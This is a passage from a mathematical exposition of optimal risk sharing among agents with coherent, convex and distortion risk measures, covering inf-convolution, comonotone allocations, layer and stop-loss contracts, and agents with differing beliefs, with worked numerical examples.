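When agents have general utility functions, bargaining power affects who bears the loss as well as who pays, because their Pareto optimal allocations come from minimising weighted sums, and different weights can assign the risk differently. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) point out in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* that translation invariance lets institutions leave the allocation to their analysts and the payments to their executives. They have insurers, firms and governments in mind, and consider the model less suitable for households that share risks informally to keep their consumption steady.

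With three or more agents, a subgroup can threaten to leave. Suppose a second insurer uses the same rule as the first. The manufacturer can reach the sum of 105 with either insurer, and using both does not lower it. If the first insurer asks for more than 30, the second can undercut it, so 30 is the only price at which no subgroup gains by leaving. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove that if all agents have convex risk measures, the gain can always be divided so that no subgroup would do better on its own.

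### The combined risk measure

The combined risk measure of the group is

R(X) = inf { ρ₁(Y₁) + … + ρₙ(Yₙ) }, over all allocations Y₁, …, Yₙ of X.

The infimum, written inf, is the largest number that none of the sums falls below. The existence question is whether some allocation attains it. Much of the literature calls R the inf-convolution of the individual measures.

If R is finite, it inherits coherence from the agents' risk measures. Subadditivity holds because adding nearly optimal allocations of X and X′ part by part gives an allocation of X + X′, and each agent's measured risk is then at most the sum of that agent's risks in the two original allocations. Translation invariance holds because one agent can take any extra cash, and monotonicity holds because one agent can take any reduction in the total.

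Since any agent could take the whole loss, R(X) is at most ρᵢ(X) for every i. Righi and Moresco (2020) observe in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* that, when the ρᵢ are coherent, R is the largest convex risk measure with this property. R(X) can be strictly below the smallest ρᵢ(X), as it is for L, where R(L) is 105 and the individual values are 125 and 108.75. A corporate group with subsidiaries under two different capital rules can therefore hold less capital against L than either rule would require of a single firm.

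The dual set of R has a simple description when the members are coherent. A measure Q belongs to it if E_Q[X] ≤ R(X) for every total X, which means that

E_Q[Y₁] + … + E_Q[Yₙ] ≤ ρ₁(Y₁) + … + ρₙ(Yₙ)

for every choice of the Yᵢ, since any choice is an allocation of its own total. Setting all parts except one to zero gives E_Q[Yᵢ] ≤ ρᵢ(Yᵢ) for each agent, so Q is in every agent's dual set. Conversely, if Q is in every dual set, adding up these inequalities gives the one above. The dual set of R is therefore the intersection of the individual dual sets.

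We can use this rule to prove that 105 is the minimum for L. The manufacturer's dual set contains the measures whose density is at most 10. The insurer's contains those whose density is at least 0.5, because half of the weight stays with P. Let Q give the outcomes 0, 50 and 200 the probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Its density is then 0.5, about 0.67 and 10 on the three events, so Q belongs to both sets. For any part Y that the manufacturer keeps, the measured risks add up to at least E_Q[Y] + E_Q[L − Y] = E_Q[L] = 0.1 · 50 + 0.5 · 200 = 105.

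For convex risk measures, the group's penalty for each probability measure is the sum of the members' penalties. The entropic penalty is inversely proportional to γ, so a group of two entropic agents is also entropic, with 1/γ equal to 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂. Two agents, each with γ = 0.01, are equivalent to one with γ = 0.005, and their combined measured risk for L is 24.18, compared with 34.84 for either alone.

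### Bets without limit

The intersection of the dual sets can be empty. Suppose one agent believes a coin will land heads with probability 0.5, another believes the probability is 0.6, and each measures risk by expected loss. If the first agent promises to pay the second an amount t on heads, the promise adds 0.5t to the first agent's risk and subtracts 0.6t from the second's, so the total risk falls by 0.1t. If the second agent pays 0.55t for the promise, each is better off by 0.05t. They can make t as large as they like, so R is minus infinity and no allocation is optimal.

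Any two coherent agents whose dual sets do not overlap can find such a bet. Separating the two sets, as in the proof of the dual representation, gives a loss Z whose expected value under every measure in the first set is lower, by at least a fixed positive amount, than under any measure in the second. Then ρ₁(Z) + ρ₂(−Z) is negative, and by positive homogeneity the agents can multiply the gain by scaling up the bet. Three agents can have such a bet even if each pair shares a measure, because the three sets may still have no measure in common.

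Righi and Moresco state that the combined measure of coherent agents is always finite and that the intersection is never empty. The coin bet is a counterexample, and Filipović and Svindland (2008) give another of the same type in *Optimal Capital and Risk Allocations for Law- and Cash-Invariant Convex Functions*. Righi and Moresco mistakenly assume that positive homogeneity forces R(0) = 0, when it also permits R(0) to be minus infinity.

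Law invariance under a common P rules out these bets. P is in the dual set of every law-invariant coherent measure, so it is in the intersection of the agents' dual sets, no matter how many agents there are or how much their attitudes to risk differ. The agents may still have reasons to trade, as the manufacturer and the insurer do, but their gains from trading are limited.

The lower bound for single agents gives the limit. For every allocation,

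ρ₁(Y₁) + … + ρₙ(Yₙ) ≥ E[Y₁] + … + E[Yₙ] = E[X].

A group cannot reduce its total measured risk below the expected loss, either by adding members or by using more elaborate contracts. For L, this lower bound is 17.5. The bound also holds for law-invariant convex measures with ρᵢ(0) = 0.

### Making every part rise with the total

Minimising over all allocations looks difficult because each part can depend on the state in any way. A 1994 theorem by Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson reduces the problem to contracts that depend only on the total loss. For every allocation Y₁, …, Yₙ of X, there are non-decreasing functions f₁, …, fₙ, with f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x) = x, such that each fᵢ(X) is at most Yᵢ in convex order. The new parts are comonotone, and none is more spread out than the part it replaces. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*, trace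 the idea to Borch's work on expected-utility agents. Landsberger and Meilijson made it independent of preferences, and later authors extended it from losses with finitely many values to all losses with a finite mean.

The construction has two steps. The first replaces each part with its average over all states in which the total is the same. In an example from Blier-Wong and Lauzier, each of two firms loses 1 if its own fair coin lands heads. When exactly one coin lands heads, the total is 1 and one firm bears all of it. After averaging, each firm bears 1/2 in those states. A firm's mean loss is still 1/2, but its ES_0.5 falls from 1 to 0.75.

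After this step, each part is a function of the total, though a part may fall as the total rises. For example, the insurer might cover the manufacturer's moderate losses under a policy that excludes catastrophes.

| Total loss L | Probability | Insurer before | Manufacturer before | Insurer after | Manufacturer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
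| 200 | 0.05 | 0 | 200 | 37.5 | 162.5 |

When the total rises from 50 to 200, the insurer's part falls by 50, so the manufacturer's part has to rise by 200, which is 50 more than the total rises. It is therefore possible to bring each party's two amounts closer together at the same time. The second step moves 12.5 from the insurer to the manufacturer when L is 50, and 37.5 from the manufacturer to the insurer when L is 200. Neither mean changes, because 0.15 · 12.5 = 0.05 · 37.5. The insurer's two amounts become equal, and the difference between the manufacturer's two amounts falls from 200 to 150.

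Both agents gain, since the manufacturer's ES_0.9 falls from 100 to 87.5 and the insurer's measured risk from 28.75 to 22.5. The two risks add up to 128.75 under the original policy, which is worse than no insurance at all, and to 110 under the new one. If a part still falls somewhere, one repeats the step. Filipović and Svindland note that for two agents and a total with k possible values, at most k(k − 1)/2 rounds are enough.

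The change also removes a bad incentive. Under the original policy, the insurer would have been better off if a loss of 50 had grown to 200. When every part is a non-decreasing function of the total, nobody can reduce their own part by making the total larger.

Law-invariant coherent and convex risk measures respect convex order, so replacing an allocation in this way never raises any agent's measured risk. The search for an optimum can therefore be limited to these replacement allocations. R is also law-invariant, because if X′ has the same distribution as X, then fᵢ(X′) has the same distribution as fᵢ(X), and the agents can share X′ at the same measured risk. R therefore has the Fatou property. Without law invariance, R can lack this property even if every agent's risk measure has it.

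*Pareto efficiency for the concave order and multivariate comonotonicity* (2009) adds that any allocation that is not comonotone can be strictly improved. So if all agents strictly dislike spread, every optimal allocation is comonotone. Agents who use expected shortfall may be indifferent to some changes in spread, so they can also have optimal allocations that are not comonotone.

### Why the minimum is attained

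Apart from cash, a comonotone allocation of L consists of two numbers. Let the insurer take u of the first 50 and v of the next 150. The insurer counts each unit of the lower layer as 0.6 and each unit of the upper layer as 0.525, while the manufacturer counts them as 1 and 0.5. The sum of the measured risks is therefore

125 − 0.4u + 0.025v, with u between 0 and 50 and v between 0 and 150.

A continuous function on a closed rectangle attains its minimum, and this one attains it at u = 50 and v = 0. These values give the two layers from the beginning of the section, with the sum of 105.

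If the total X has infinitely many possible values, a function f replaces the two numbers, and one agent takes f(X) while the other takes X − f(X). Since neither part falls as the total rises, f never rises faster than the total. The agents can shift cash so that f is 0 at the smallest value of X. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, any sequence of such functions on a bounded interval has a uniformly convergent subsequence, so these functions can replace the closed rectangle in the argument.

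We now take a sequence of allocations whose measured risks have sums approaching R(X), and pass to a limit f. Monotonicity and translation invariance ensure that a measured risk never changes by more than the largest change in the loss. The measured risks therefore converge, and those of the limiting allocation sum to R(X). Jouini and colleagues use this argument to prove that a solution exists for two agents with law-invariant convex risk measures and a bounded total loss.

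Filipović and Svindland proved that a solution exists for any finite number of agents and for losses with a finite moment of order p ≥ 1. Their theorem does not require monotonicity, so it also covers agents who use the mean plus a multiple of the variance. To go from two agents to three, they treat the first two as one agent, whose combined measure is again law-invariant and convex, and split the total between that agent and the third. Carlier and Lachapelle (2010), in *A numerical approach for a class of risk-sharing problems*, also proceed one agent at a time. Their proof for two agents puts one agent's part into increasing order and gives the remainder to the other. This method does not extend directly to three agents.

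Without law invariance, a total loss may have no optimal allocation even when R is finite. In an example from Jouini and colleagues, one agent uses the entropic measure under P, and the other uses the expected loss under a measure Q that gives probability zero to an event B with P(B) > 0. The first agent can always transfer one more unit of loss on B to the second. This lowers the first agent's measured risk and leaves the second's unchanged, so every allocation can be improved. If γ = 1, P(B) = 0.2 and Q is P conditioned on B not occurring, the sum of the two measured risks for a total loss of zero can get arbitrarily close to log 0.8, about −0.223, but never reaches it. Jouini and colleagues also describe an example by Freddy Delbaen in which both agents use coherent risk measures and R is the expected loss under P, yet some total loss has no optimal allocation.

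### Which groups reach the expected loss

A group reaches the floor E[X] if one member is risk neutral, since that member can take the whole loss. Conversely, if a finite group whose members all use coherent, law-invariant risk measures has R(X) = E[X] for even one bounded, non-constant total loss X, then some member's risk measure is the expected value.

The proof combines the existence theorem with strictness, the fact that a law-invariant coherent measure other than the expected value exceeds the mean at every non-constant loss. Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be an optimal allocation of X. Then

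(ρ₁(Y₁) − E[Y₁]) + … + (ρₙ(Yₙ) − E[Yₙ]) = R(X) − E[X] = 0.

No bracket is negative, so each one is zero. Since X is not constant, at least one Yᵢ is not constant, and by strictness that agent's risk measure is the expected value. The group then reaches the floor for every total. The collapse to the mean therefore applies to the group as well as to a single agent, so cautious agents cannot become risk neutral together by sharing a given loss.

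If the dual sets of two law-invariant agents each contain a measure besides P, the two sets must share a measure besides P. For the manufacturer and the insurer, the Q used above is one such measure.

The proof depends on coherence. The convex rule with an allowance of 20, from the discussion of weaker assumptions, gives L a measured risk of exactly 17.5, although an agent who uses it is not risk neutral. The proof also requires an optimal allocation to exist. Filipović and Svindland consider an agent whose measure assigns the expected value to every loss that is bounded above and infinity to all others. This measure is not lower semicontinuous. Suppose this agent shares an unbounded loss X with one who uses expected shortfall. If the first agent takes the outcomes below a high threshold and the second takes the rest, the sum of their measured risks approaches E[X] as the threshold rises.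 No allocation reaches E[X], because the second agent must always bear an unbounded part and measures it above its mean.

Infinite groups can also approach the floor without a risk-neutral member. Let agent k use expected shortfall at level 1/k. If agent k takes all of L, the measured risk is ES_{1/k}(L), which is 17.68 for k = 100 and tends to 17.5 as k grows. No optimal allocation exists, because it would have to give every agent a constant part, and constants cannot add up to L. Righi and Moresco state that an optimal allocation exists for every countable collection of law-invariant convex measures, but this example shows that infinite collections need a further condition. The weights they attach to the agents do not affect the argument.

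### Why optimal parts need not be unique

Adding side payments to an optimal allocation gives other optimal allocations, so an optimal allocation can be unique only up to side payments, and often it isn't unique even in that sense. If two agents are risk neutral, every allocation is optimal. If both use ES_0.9, every comonotone division of L is optimal and their risks sum to 125, whether each takes half or one takes the lower layer and the other the upper.

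The agents do not need identical measures for this. Filipović and Svindland give an example that amounts to a free lottery ticket. Suppose the ticket pays 100 with probability 0.01, and one agent uses ES_0.8 while the other uses ES_0.9. The gain lies outside both the worst 20 percent and the worst 10 percent of outcomes, so both agents measure the ticket's risk as zero and either can have it.

The optimal allocation is unique up to cash transfers if all agents except possibly one have strictly convex risk measures. Strict convexity here means that the convexity inequality is strict whenever two losses differ by more than a constant. If two optimal allocations differed by more than cash, their average would also be an allocation, and its total measured risk would be below the minimum, which is impossible. Entropic measures satisfy this condition, but coherent measures never do, because the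 measured risk of the average of X and 2X equals the average of their measured risks.

Coherent agents can still have a unique optimum. When an agent who uses ES_0.9 shares a loss with a risk-neutral one, the minimum sum of their measured risks is the expected loss, so at an optimum the first agent's part must have a measured risk equal to its mean. Only constants have this property under ES_0.9. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the entire loss, and the two agents negotiate only the price.

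## Who takes which part of the loss

If a group includes a risk-neutral agent, that agent takes the whole loss. Other groups may divide the loss into layers, as the manufacturer and the insurer did with L. When all the agents have coherent distortion risk measures, some division into layers is always optimal, and a single comparison determines who takes each layer.

### The cheapest agent for each layer

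Suppose the total loss X is never negative and agent i has a distortion risk measure with a concave function gᵢ. Cut X into thin layers, as in the derivation of the distortion formula. The layer at height x costs its holder money only if X exceeds x, so agent i's measured risk for it is gᵢ(P(X > x)) per unit of thickness. This is the lowest price at which the agent would take the layer. It does not depend on which other layers the agent holds, because all layers are comonotone. The group's total is therefore smallest if each layer goes to the agent who charges least:

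R(X) = ∫ min{g₁(P(X > x)), …, gₙ(P(X > x))} dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

The combined measure is itself a distortion risk measure, and its function is the pointwise minimum of the agents' functions.

To prove this, let hᵢ(x) be the share of the layer at height x that agent i takes in some comonotone allocation. The shares at each height add up to 1, so the average of the agents' charges there, weighted by their shares, is at least the lowest charge. It equals the lowest charge exactly when only agents with that charge have a positive share. *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (Ghossoub, Zhu and Chong, 2024) gives the result in this if-and-only-if form. Allocations that are not comonotone cannot do better, since agents with concave distortion functions dislike spread.

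Jouini and colleagues derive the same function from the dual sets. A measure Q belongs to the dual set of agent i if Q(B) ≤ gᵢ(P(B)) for every event B. So Q belongs to all the dual sets exactly when Q(B) ≤ minᵢ gᵢ(P(B)) for every B. This minimum is concave because each gᵢ is concave.

Two agents share L. Agent A uses ES_0.8, so g(t) = min(5t, 1). Agent B puts weight 0.7 on the expected value and 0.3 on the worst case, so g(t) = 0.3 + 0.7t for t above 0. The table also includes a risk-neutral agent C, who joins later.

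| Layer of L | Probability of reaching it | A charges | B charges | C charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0.20 | 50 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.05 | 37.5 | 50.25 | 7.5 |
| All of L | | 87.5 | 72.25 | 17.5 |

Without C, B takes the first 50 at 22 and A takes the rest at 37.5, for a total of 59.5. If B originally owned L, A has sold B an insurance policy with a deductible of 50. If A owned it, B has sold A a policy that pays at most 50.

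A charges more than B for L as a whole but less for the upper layer. The two distortion functions cross at t = 0.3/4.3, or about 0.07, so for any total loss, A takes the layers with a probability below that and B takes the rest. Who takes the very rare layers depends on how steeply g rises from zero. A's function has a slope of 5 there, while B's jumps straight to 0.3.

If several agents tie for the lowest charge, they can divide the layer as they like. Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics*, divide it equally. The optimal comonotone allocation is unique up to cash if a single agent has the lowest charge at almost every height between the smallest and largest values of X. Lauzier, Lin and Wang weight the heights by the distribution of X instead. This does not work for L, because their condition then covers only the heights 0, 50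 and 200, and all agents charge zero at 200.

Two functions can cross more than once. Lauzier and colleagues describe a contract with both a deductible and an upper limit between Anne, who uses the Gini deviation, and Bob, who uses the mean–median deviation. The Gini deviation is half the expected absolute difference between two independent copies of a loss, and the mean–median deviation is the expected distance from the median. Neither is coherent, but adding the mean makes them so. Suppose Anne uses the mean plus the Gini deviation, with g(t) = 2t − t², and Bob uses the mean plus 0.8 times the mean–median deviation, with g(t) = t + 0.8 · min(t, 1 − t). Bob's g is lower when t is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and Anne's is lower in between. If the loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, Anne covers the part from 20 to 80 and Bob keeps the rest. The sum of their risk measures is then 66.4,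 only slightly below the 66.7 that Anne would report if she took the whole loss.

If every agent uses a weighted average of finitely many expected shortfalls, none of which is the worst case, the distortion functions are piecewise linear, and any two of them switch order only finitely often. Jouini and colleagues conclude that each agent's part of the total loss X is then a finite sum of multiples of max(X − c, 0), with various thresholds c. Insurers call such a payment a stop-loss contract, and in financial markets it is an option on X.

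### Agents who use several distortion functions

A general law-invariant coherent measure is the largest of several distortion risk measures, and its charge for one layer can depend on the others. Ghossoub and colleagues extend the rule to such agents. Let agent i have a closed, convex set of distortion functions. Then

R(X) = sup ∫ min{g₁(P(X > x)), …, gₙ(P(X > x))} dx,

where the supremum runs over all ways of choosing one function from each agent's set. The proof uses a minimax theorem to exchange the order of choosing the allocation and choosing the functions. With the functions fixed, the layer rule solves the remaining problem.

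Suppose the manufacturer, who uses ES_0.9, shares L with an agent D, who uses the larger of ES_0.8 and the equal mixture of expected value and worst case. Let D take the whole lower layer and a share h of the upper one. D's measured risk is the larger of 50 + 37.5h and 30 + 78.75h, and the manufacturer's is 75 · (1 − h). The sum is

max(125 − 37.5h, 105 + 3.75h),

which is smallest at h = 16/33, about 0.485, where it equals 106.8. D and the manufacturer should therefore split the upper layer almost equally, although neither would share a layer with an agent whose single distortion function gave a different charge for it.

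The supremum in the formula is attained when D uses the function that puts weight 1/11 on ES_0.8 and 10/11 on the mixture. D then charges 75 for the upper layer, the same as the manufacturer. The layer rule therefore allows any split of that layer, but only one split is optimal. So for agents with several distortion functions, giving each layer to an agent who charges the least for it is necessary but not sufficient for optimality.

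### When one agent takes everything

An agent can take the whole loss if its distortion function is nowhere above any other agent's. When all agents use expected shortfall, the agent with the lowest level p meets this condition, because the distortion function min(t/(1 − p), 1) never falls as p rises. Filipović and Svindland show that the combined measure of two such agents is the expected shortfall at the lower of their levels.

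For example, if A shares L with the manufacturer, the smallest total measured risk is 87.5, which is A's own measured risk for L. A, the less cautious agent, can therefore take the whole loss. Both agents measure the risk of the lower layer as 50, so either can take it. A measures the risk of the upper layer as 37.5 and the manufacturer measures it as 75, so A has to take that layer to keep the total at 87.5.

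A risk-neutral agent has g(t) = t, which lies strictly below every other concave distortion function for t between 0 and 1. When C joins A and B, the total therefore falls from 59.5 to 17.5, and A and B keep only constant amounts. Blier-Wong and Lauzier call this kind of gain risk-bearing capacity and distinguish it from diversification. C brings no loss that could offset L, but its risk measure assigns L a lower value than A's or B's does.

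The strictness result used earlier implies that the same is true of every agent who is not risk neutral and uses a coherent, law-invariant risk measure, whether or not it is a distortion risk measure. Convex measures that are not coherent can be an exception, since an agent who uses the earlier rule with an allowance of 20 could keep all of L.

In the classic contract of Arrow and Borch, as Ghossoub and colleagues recall, a risk-neutral insurer covers all losses above a deductible for a policyholder who maximises expected utility. The layer rule gives a similar contract if insurance is costly. Suppose C has costs of k for every 1 of expected claims, so covering a layer costs (1 + k)t per unit. B should then keep a layer if g(t) is less than (1 + k)t. Because g is concave, g(t)/t never rises with t, so B keeps the lowest layers, which losses reach most often. If k is 1.5, a deliberately high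 value, B keeps the first 50 at a charge of 22, since cover would cost 25. C takes the upper layer for 18.75, well below B's own charge of 50.25.

### Identical agents and a common loss

If all agents have the same coherent risk measure ρ, they gain nothing by splitting one common loss X. Subadditivity gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y₁) + … + ρ(Yₙ) for every allocation, so no division has a lower total risk than leaving the whole loss with one agent. This holds even if ρ is not law-invariant. The agents can still gain if they start with separate losses and pool them.

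Dividing the loss into proportional shares never raises the total risk, by positive homogeneity. Dividing it into layers doesn't either if the agents have a common distortion risk measure, because such a measure is additive for comonotone parts. But if two agents both measure risk like D and each takes one layer of L, their total risk rises, as it did for the insurer who sold cover in slices.

Contracts that assign the loss at random can be worse still. Suppose two agents who both use ES_0.9 toss a coin to decide who pays for L. Each then faces a loss of 200 with probability 0.025 and 50 with probability 0.075, which has a measured risk of 87.5. Their total measured risk is 175 instead of 125.

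*Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) applies the case where everyone uses the same distortion risk measure to banking regulation. If every bank follows the Basel rules and uses expected shortfall at level 0.975, every comonotone allocation that leaves no bank worse off is Pareto optimal. The banks then have reason to prefer one comonotone division over another only if their internal risk measures differ.

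Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2024) show in *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* that agents with the same distortion function cannot gain by sharing a bounded loss, whatever the loss, if and only if the function is concave.

### Sharing in proportion to risk tolerance

Entropic agents divide a loss quite differently. Call δ = 1/γ an agent's risk tolerance. The entropic measure can be written as δ · ρ(X/δ), where ρ(X) = log E[exp(X)] is the same for everyone. Let T be the sum of all tolerances. For any allocation of X, convexity gives

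Σ δᵢ · ρ(Yᵢ/δᵢ) ≥ T · ρ(Σ (δᵢ/T) · (Yᵢ/δᵢ)) = T · ρ(X/T).

If each agent takes the share δᵢ/T of the total loss X, then Yᵢ/δᵢ equals X/T for every agent and the two sides are equal. The agents should therefore share X in proportion to their risk tolerances.

The inequality above uses only convexity, so the argument works for any convex ρ that the agents scale in this way. Righi and Moresco point out that the rule does not require law invariance. Barrieu and El Karoui (2007), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures*, derive the rule for two agents and connect it to the proportional pooling that Borch found for utility functions.

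Suppose two entropic agents with γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.03 share L. Their risk tolerances, 1/γ, are 100 and 33.3, so in the optimal split the first agent takes three quarters of every loss and the second takes one quarter. Their risks are then 21.70 and 7.23, for a total of 28.93. If one agent bore all of L, the risk would be 34.84 for the first agent or 102.49 for the second. If they divided L into layers instead, with the second agent taking the first 50 of any loss and the first agent taking the rest, the total would be 33.66.

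Each additional unit of the same risk adds more to an entropic agent's measured risk than the one before, so spreading every layer over all the agents lowers the total. Even an agent who starts with no loss takes a share, as Barrieu and El Karoui note. Under expected shortfall, by contrast, an agent takes none of a layer that would add twice as much to their measured risk as to another agent's. Identical entropic agents also gain from sharing a loss. Ten of them with γ = 0.01 have a combined measured risk of 18.59 for L, close to the mean, whereas the combined figure for ten agents who all use ES_0.9 remains 125.

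If agents have different kinds of strictly concave utility, there may be no simple formula for who takes which part of the loss. Carlier and Lachapelle note that in large groups, the others typically fully insure some of the agents over certain ranges of the total, and that the number of possible patterns grows quickly. Their algorithm applies the layer rule repeatedly. At each step, it computes what each agent would charge to take slightly more of each layer, given what they already hold. It then moves the current allocation part of the way towards the one that gives each layer to the agent who would charge least for it.

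### Stop-loss contracts

Jouini and colleagues also consider an agent who uses expected shortfall and shares a loss with somebody more sensitive to extreme outcomes. They assume that the second agent's convex, law-invariant measure has two properties. It must rise strictly whenever that agent's part gets worse with positive probability, and it must fall strictly whenever the worst outcomes of that part are replaced with their average, unless those outcomes are all equal. The entropic measure, the semi-deviation measure and B's measure have both properties, but expected shortfall has neither.

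Under these assumptions, there is a threshold k such that the first agent takes max(X − k, 0) and the second takes min(X, k). This is the only optimal comonotone allocation, up to a constant cash transfer between the agents.

The proof uses a probability measure Q that attains the supremum in both agents' dual representations. Its density cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), the cap for ES_p, and the first property of the second agent makes it positive everywhere. Where the density is below the cap, the first agent's part must be constant. Otherwise, shifting some of Q's probability from that agent's better outcomes to worse ones would raise the expected loss. Where the density equals the cap, the second agent's part must be constant. Replacing it there with its average would leave the expected loss under Q unchanged but, by the second property, lower the measured risk. Since the density rises with the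 total loss, the first agent bears only what lies above some threshold and the second only what lies below it.

Suppose A shares L with an entropic agent whose γ is 0.02. The density reaches A's cap of 5 at k = 104.3, so A pays only the part of the loss above 104.3, which is nothing when the loss is 50 and 95.7 when it is 200. The two agents' risks add up to 47.75, compared with 87.5 if A held all of L and 68.5 if the entropic agent did. If the largest loss were 2,000 instead of 200, with the same probability, k would stay the same, so A would pay 1,895.7 and the entropic agent's part would not change.

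Jouini and colleagues call expected shortfall "not so prudent" because the agent who uses it ends up with the extreme losses.

### Extreme losses and exposure limits

The criticism is partly justified. The expected shortfall of a layer at level p is at most 1/(1 − p) times the layer's expected loss, however rare and large the loss. Consider a contract that pays out 1,000,000 with probability 0.00001. The expected payment is 10, A's measured risk is 50, and B's is 300,007. If A sells the contract for 60, A's measured risk is −10, so under the rule A needs no capital beyond the premium. By positive homogeneity, A could sell a thousand such contracts on the same event and the rule would still require no extra capital.

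Raising the level changes which layers the agent takes, but not the pattern. If A used ES_0.975 instead, A would take only the even more extreme layers with probability below about 0.008.

One defence of expected shortfall is that somebody has to bear the extreme losses, and any method that minimises the sum of the agents' risk measures gives them to the agent whose measure weights them least. They go to A because B's measure weights them more. If C, who uses the expected value, is present, they go to C, so the objection applies even more strongly to the expected value. If all agents use ES_0.8, equal shares are optimal, so the concentration of extreme losses on one agent comes from differences between agents as well as from the measure.

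The sharing problem also assumes that everyone can pay. For the upper layer of L, A's capital requirement is 37.5, but the layer can cost 150. If A has only that capital, B will receive a quarter of the promised amount when the large loss occurs, so B's measured risk of 22 is wrong. This problem can arise whatever risk measure A uses, unless A holds enough to cover the worst case.

A limit on exposure deals with this, and in the example it raises the total only a little. Each unit of the upper layer that goes back from A to B adds 0.335 − 0.25 = 0.085. If A may take at most 100 of the upper layer, the total rises from 59.5 to 63.75, still well below the 72.25 that B would report alone. The existence theorem of Filipović and Svindland also allows a limit on how much an agent's part may vary. One can impose this limit by assigning infinite risk to parts that exceed it. This breaks monotonicity,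 but the theorem does not require monotonicity.

The concentration of extreme losses is therefore a reason for a supervisor not to use expected shortfall as the only constraint, but the measure can still be useful for setting capital. The objection is more serious for someone who uses expected shortfall to describe their own preferences. If A can certainly pay and still wants a limit, A does not consider a 5 percent chance of losing 150 equivalent to a certain loss of 37.5, and ES_0.8 is the wrong measure for A. A function such as B's, or an entropic measure, would represent the extra caution directly.

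## Different beliefs, quantile-based agents and restricted contracts

The sharing theorems assume that all agents use the same probability measure P, that their risk measures are convex and that they can divide the loss in any way. If the agents have different beliefs or use value at risk, they may be able to lower their total measured risk without limit. Even when an optimal division exists, the agents' shares need not rise with the total loss. Restrictions on contracts are often harmless, but some of the most common ones are not.

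### Betting on a disagreement

Suppose a brewer assigns probability 0.4 to a wet summer and a miller assigns it 0.6. They have the same conditional probabilities given a wet summer and given a dry one. Each measures risk by ES_p under their own probabilities.

The dual set of ES_p contains all measures whose density is at most 1/(1 − p). If an agent assigns an event probability a, these measures therefore assign it every probability from (a − p)/(1 − p) to a/(1 − p), as long as both bounds lie between 0 and 1. The last column shows how the total measured risk changes if the brewer promises to pay the miller 1 in a wet summer.

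| Level p | Brewer's range for a wet summer | Miller's range | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 to 0.444 | 0.556 to 0.667 | −0.111 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.533 | 0.467 to 0.8 | +0.067 |

At p = 0.1 the brewer will make the promise for 0.444 or more and the miller will pay up to 0.556, so at a price of 0.5 each gains about 0.056. They can scale up the bet without limit. At p = 0.25 the ranges overlap and the same bet would raise the total. The threshold is p = 0.2, the difference between the two probabilities.

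This rule holds generally for two agents who use the same level p. A measure belongs to both dual sets if, in every state, it gives at most 1/(1 − p) times the smaller of the two agents' probabilities. Such a measure exists exactly when the agents' probabilities differ by at most p for every event. At the regulatory level of 0.975, the agents bet without limit only if they disagree almost totally. The danger of unlimited betting is greater if one agent is less cautious. If the brewer is risk neutral, the miller needs a level of at least 1/3 to prevent it.

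Economists have studied the same condition for agents with several priors. Antoine Billot and colleagues showed in 2000 that maxmin agents whose combined wealth is certain have no reason to bet if and only if they have a prior in common. Luca Rigotti, Chris Shannon and Tomasz Strzalecki extended this in 2008 to a broad class of convex preferences. In these models, concave utility and limited wealth keep the bets finite. Coherent agents have neither, so any bet that is profitable for them is profitable at every size.

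With convex risk measures, agents can have reason to bet, but only up to a limit. The most that two agents can gain from bets alone is the smallest total penalty they assign to any one probability measure. Jouini and colleagues prove that the combined risk measure is finite exactly when some probability measure has a finite penalty for both agents. Suppose the brewer and the miller use the entropic risk measure with γ = 0.01. The probability measure that gives a wet summer the probability 0.5 has a penalty of 2.04 for each of them, and no other has a smaller total. They can therefore gain at most 4.08 in total, which they achieve if the brewer pays 20.27 in a wet summer and receives 20.27 in a dry one.

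### Sharing a loss under different beliefs

Acciaio and Svindland (2009), in *Optimal Risk Sharing with Different Reference Probabilities*, derive the optimal division of a total X between two entropic agents. With losses counted as positive, the first agent takes

Y₁ = (γ₂/(γ₁ + γ₂)) · X + (1/(γ₁ + γ₂)) · log(dP₂/dP₁),

and the second takes the rest. The agents thus share X in proportion to their risk tolerances, as they would with common beliefs, and add a side bet that does not depend on X. If the brewer and the miller share L, the brewer pays 45.27 of a loss of 50 in a wet summer but only 4.73 in a dry one. The parts are no longer functions of the total.

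Expected shortfall gives a more extreme division. Suppose p = 0.25 and both agents think that L is independent of the weather. It is then optimal for the brewer to bear all of L in a wet summer and for the miller to bear all of it in a dry one. Each agent assigns probability 0.4 to the kind of summer in which they pay, so each has a measured risk of 0.4 · 17.5/0.75 = 9.33. The total is 18.67, compared with 23.33 if either agent took the whole loss whatever the weather.

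The minimum is 18.67 because L has that expected value under a measure that belongs to both dual sets. This measure makes a wet summer as likely as a dry one, multiplies the probabilities of L = 50 and L = 200 by 16/15, and lowers the probability of L = 0 to compensate. At p = 0.2, the same division has a total of 17.5, which equals the expected loss, although neither agent is risk neutral. With common beliefs, a finite group of law-invariant coherent agents could not achieve a total equal to the expected loss unless at least one of them were risk neutral.

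The reduction comes entirely from the disagreement. If the brewer's probability is right, the probability that the miller pays is 0.6 times that of a loss, and the miller's risk is 0.6 · 17.5/0.75 = 14. With the brewer's 9.33, the total is again 23.33. A supervisor who measured both agents' risks under one probability would see no reduction.

### When an optimum exists despite disagreement

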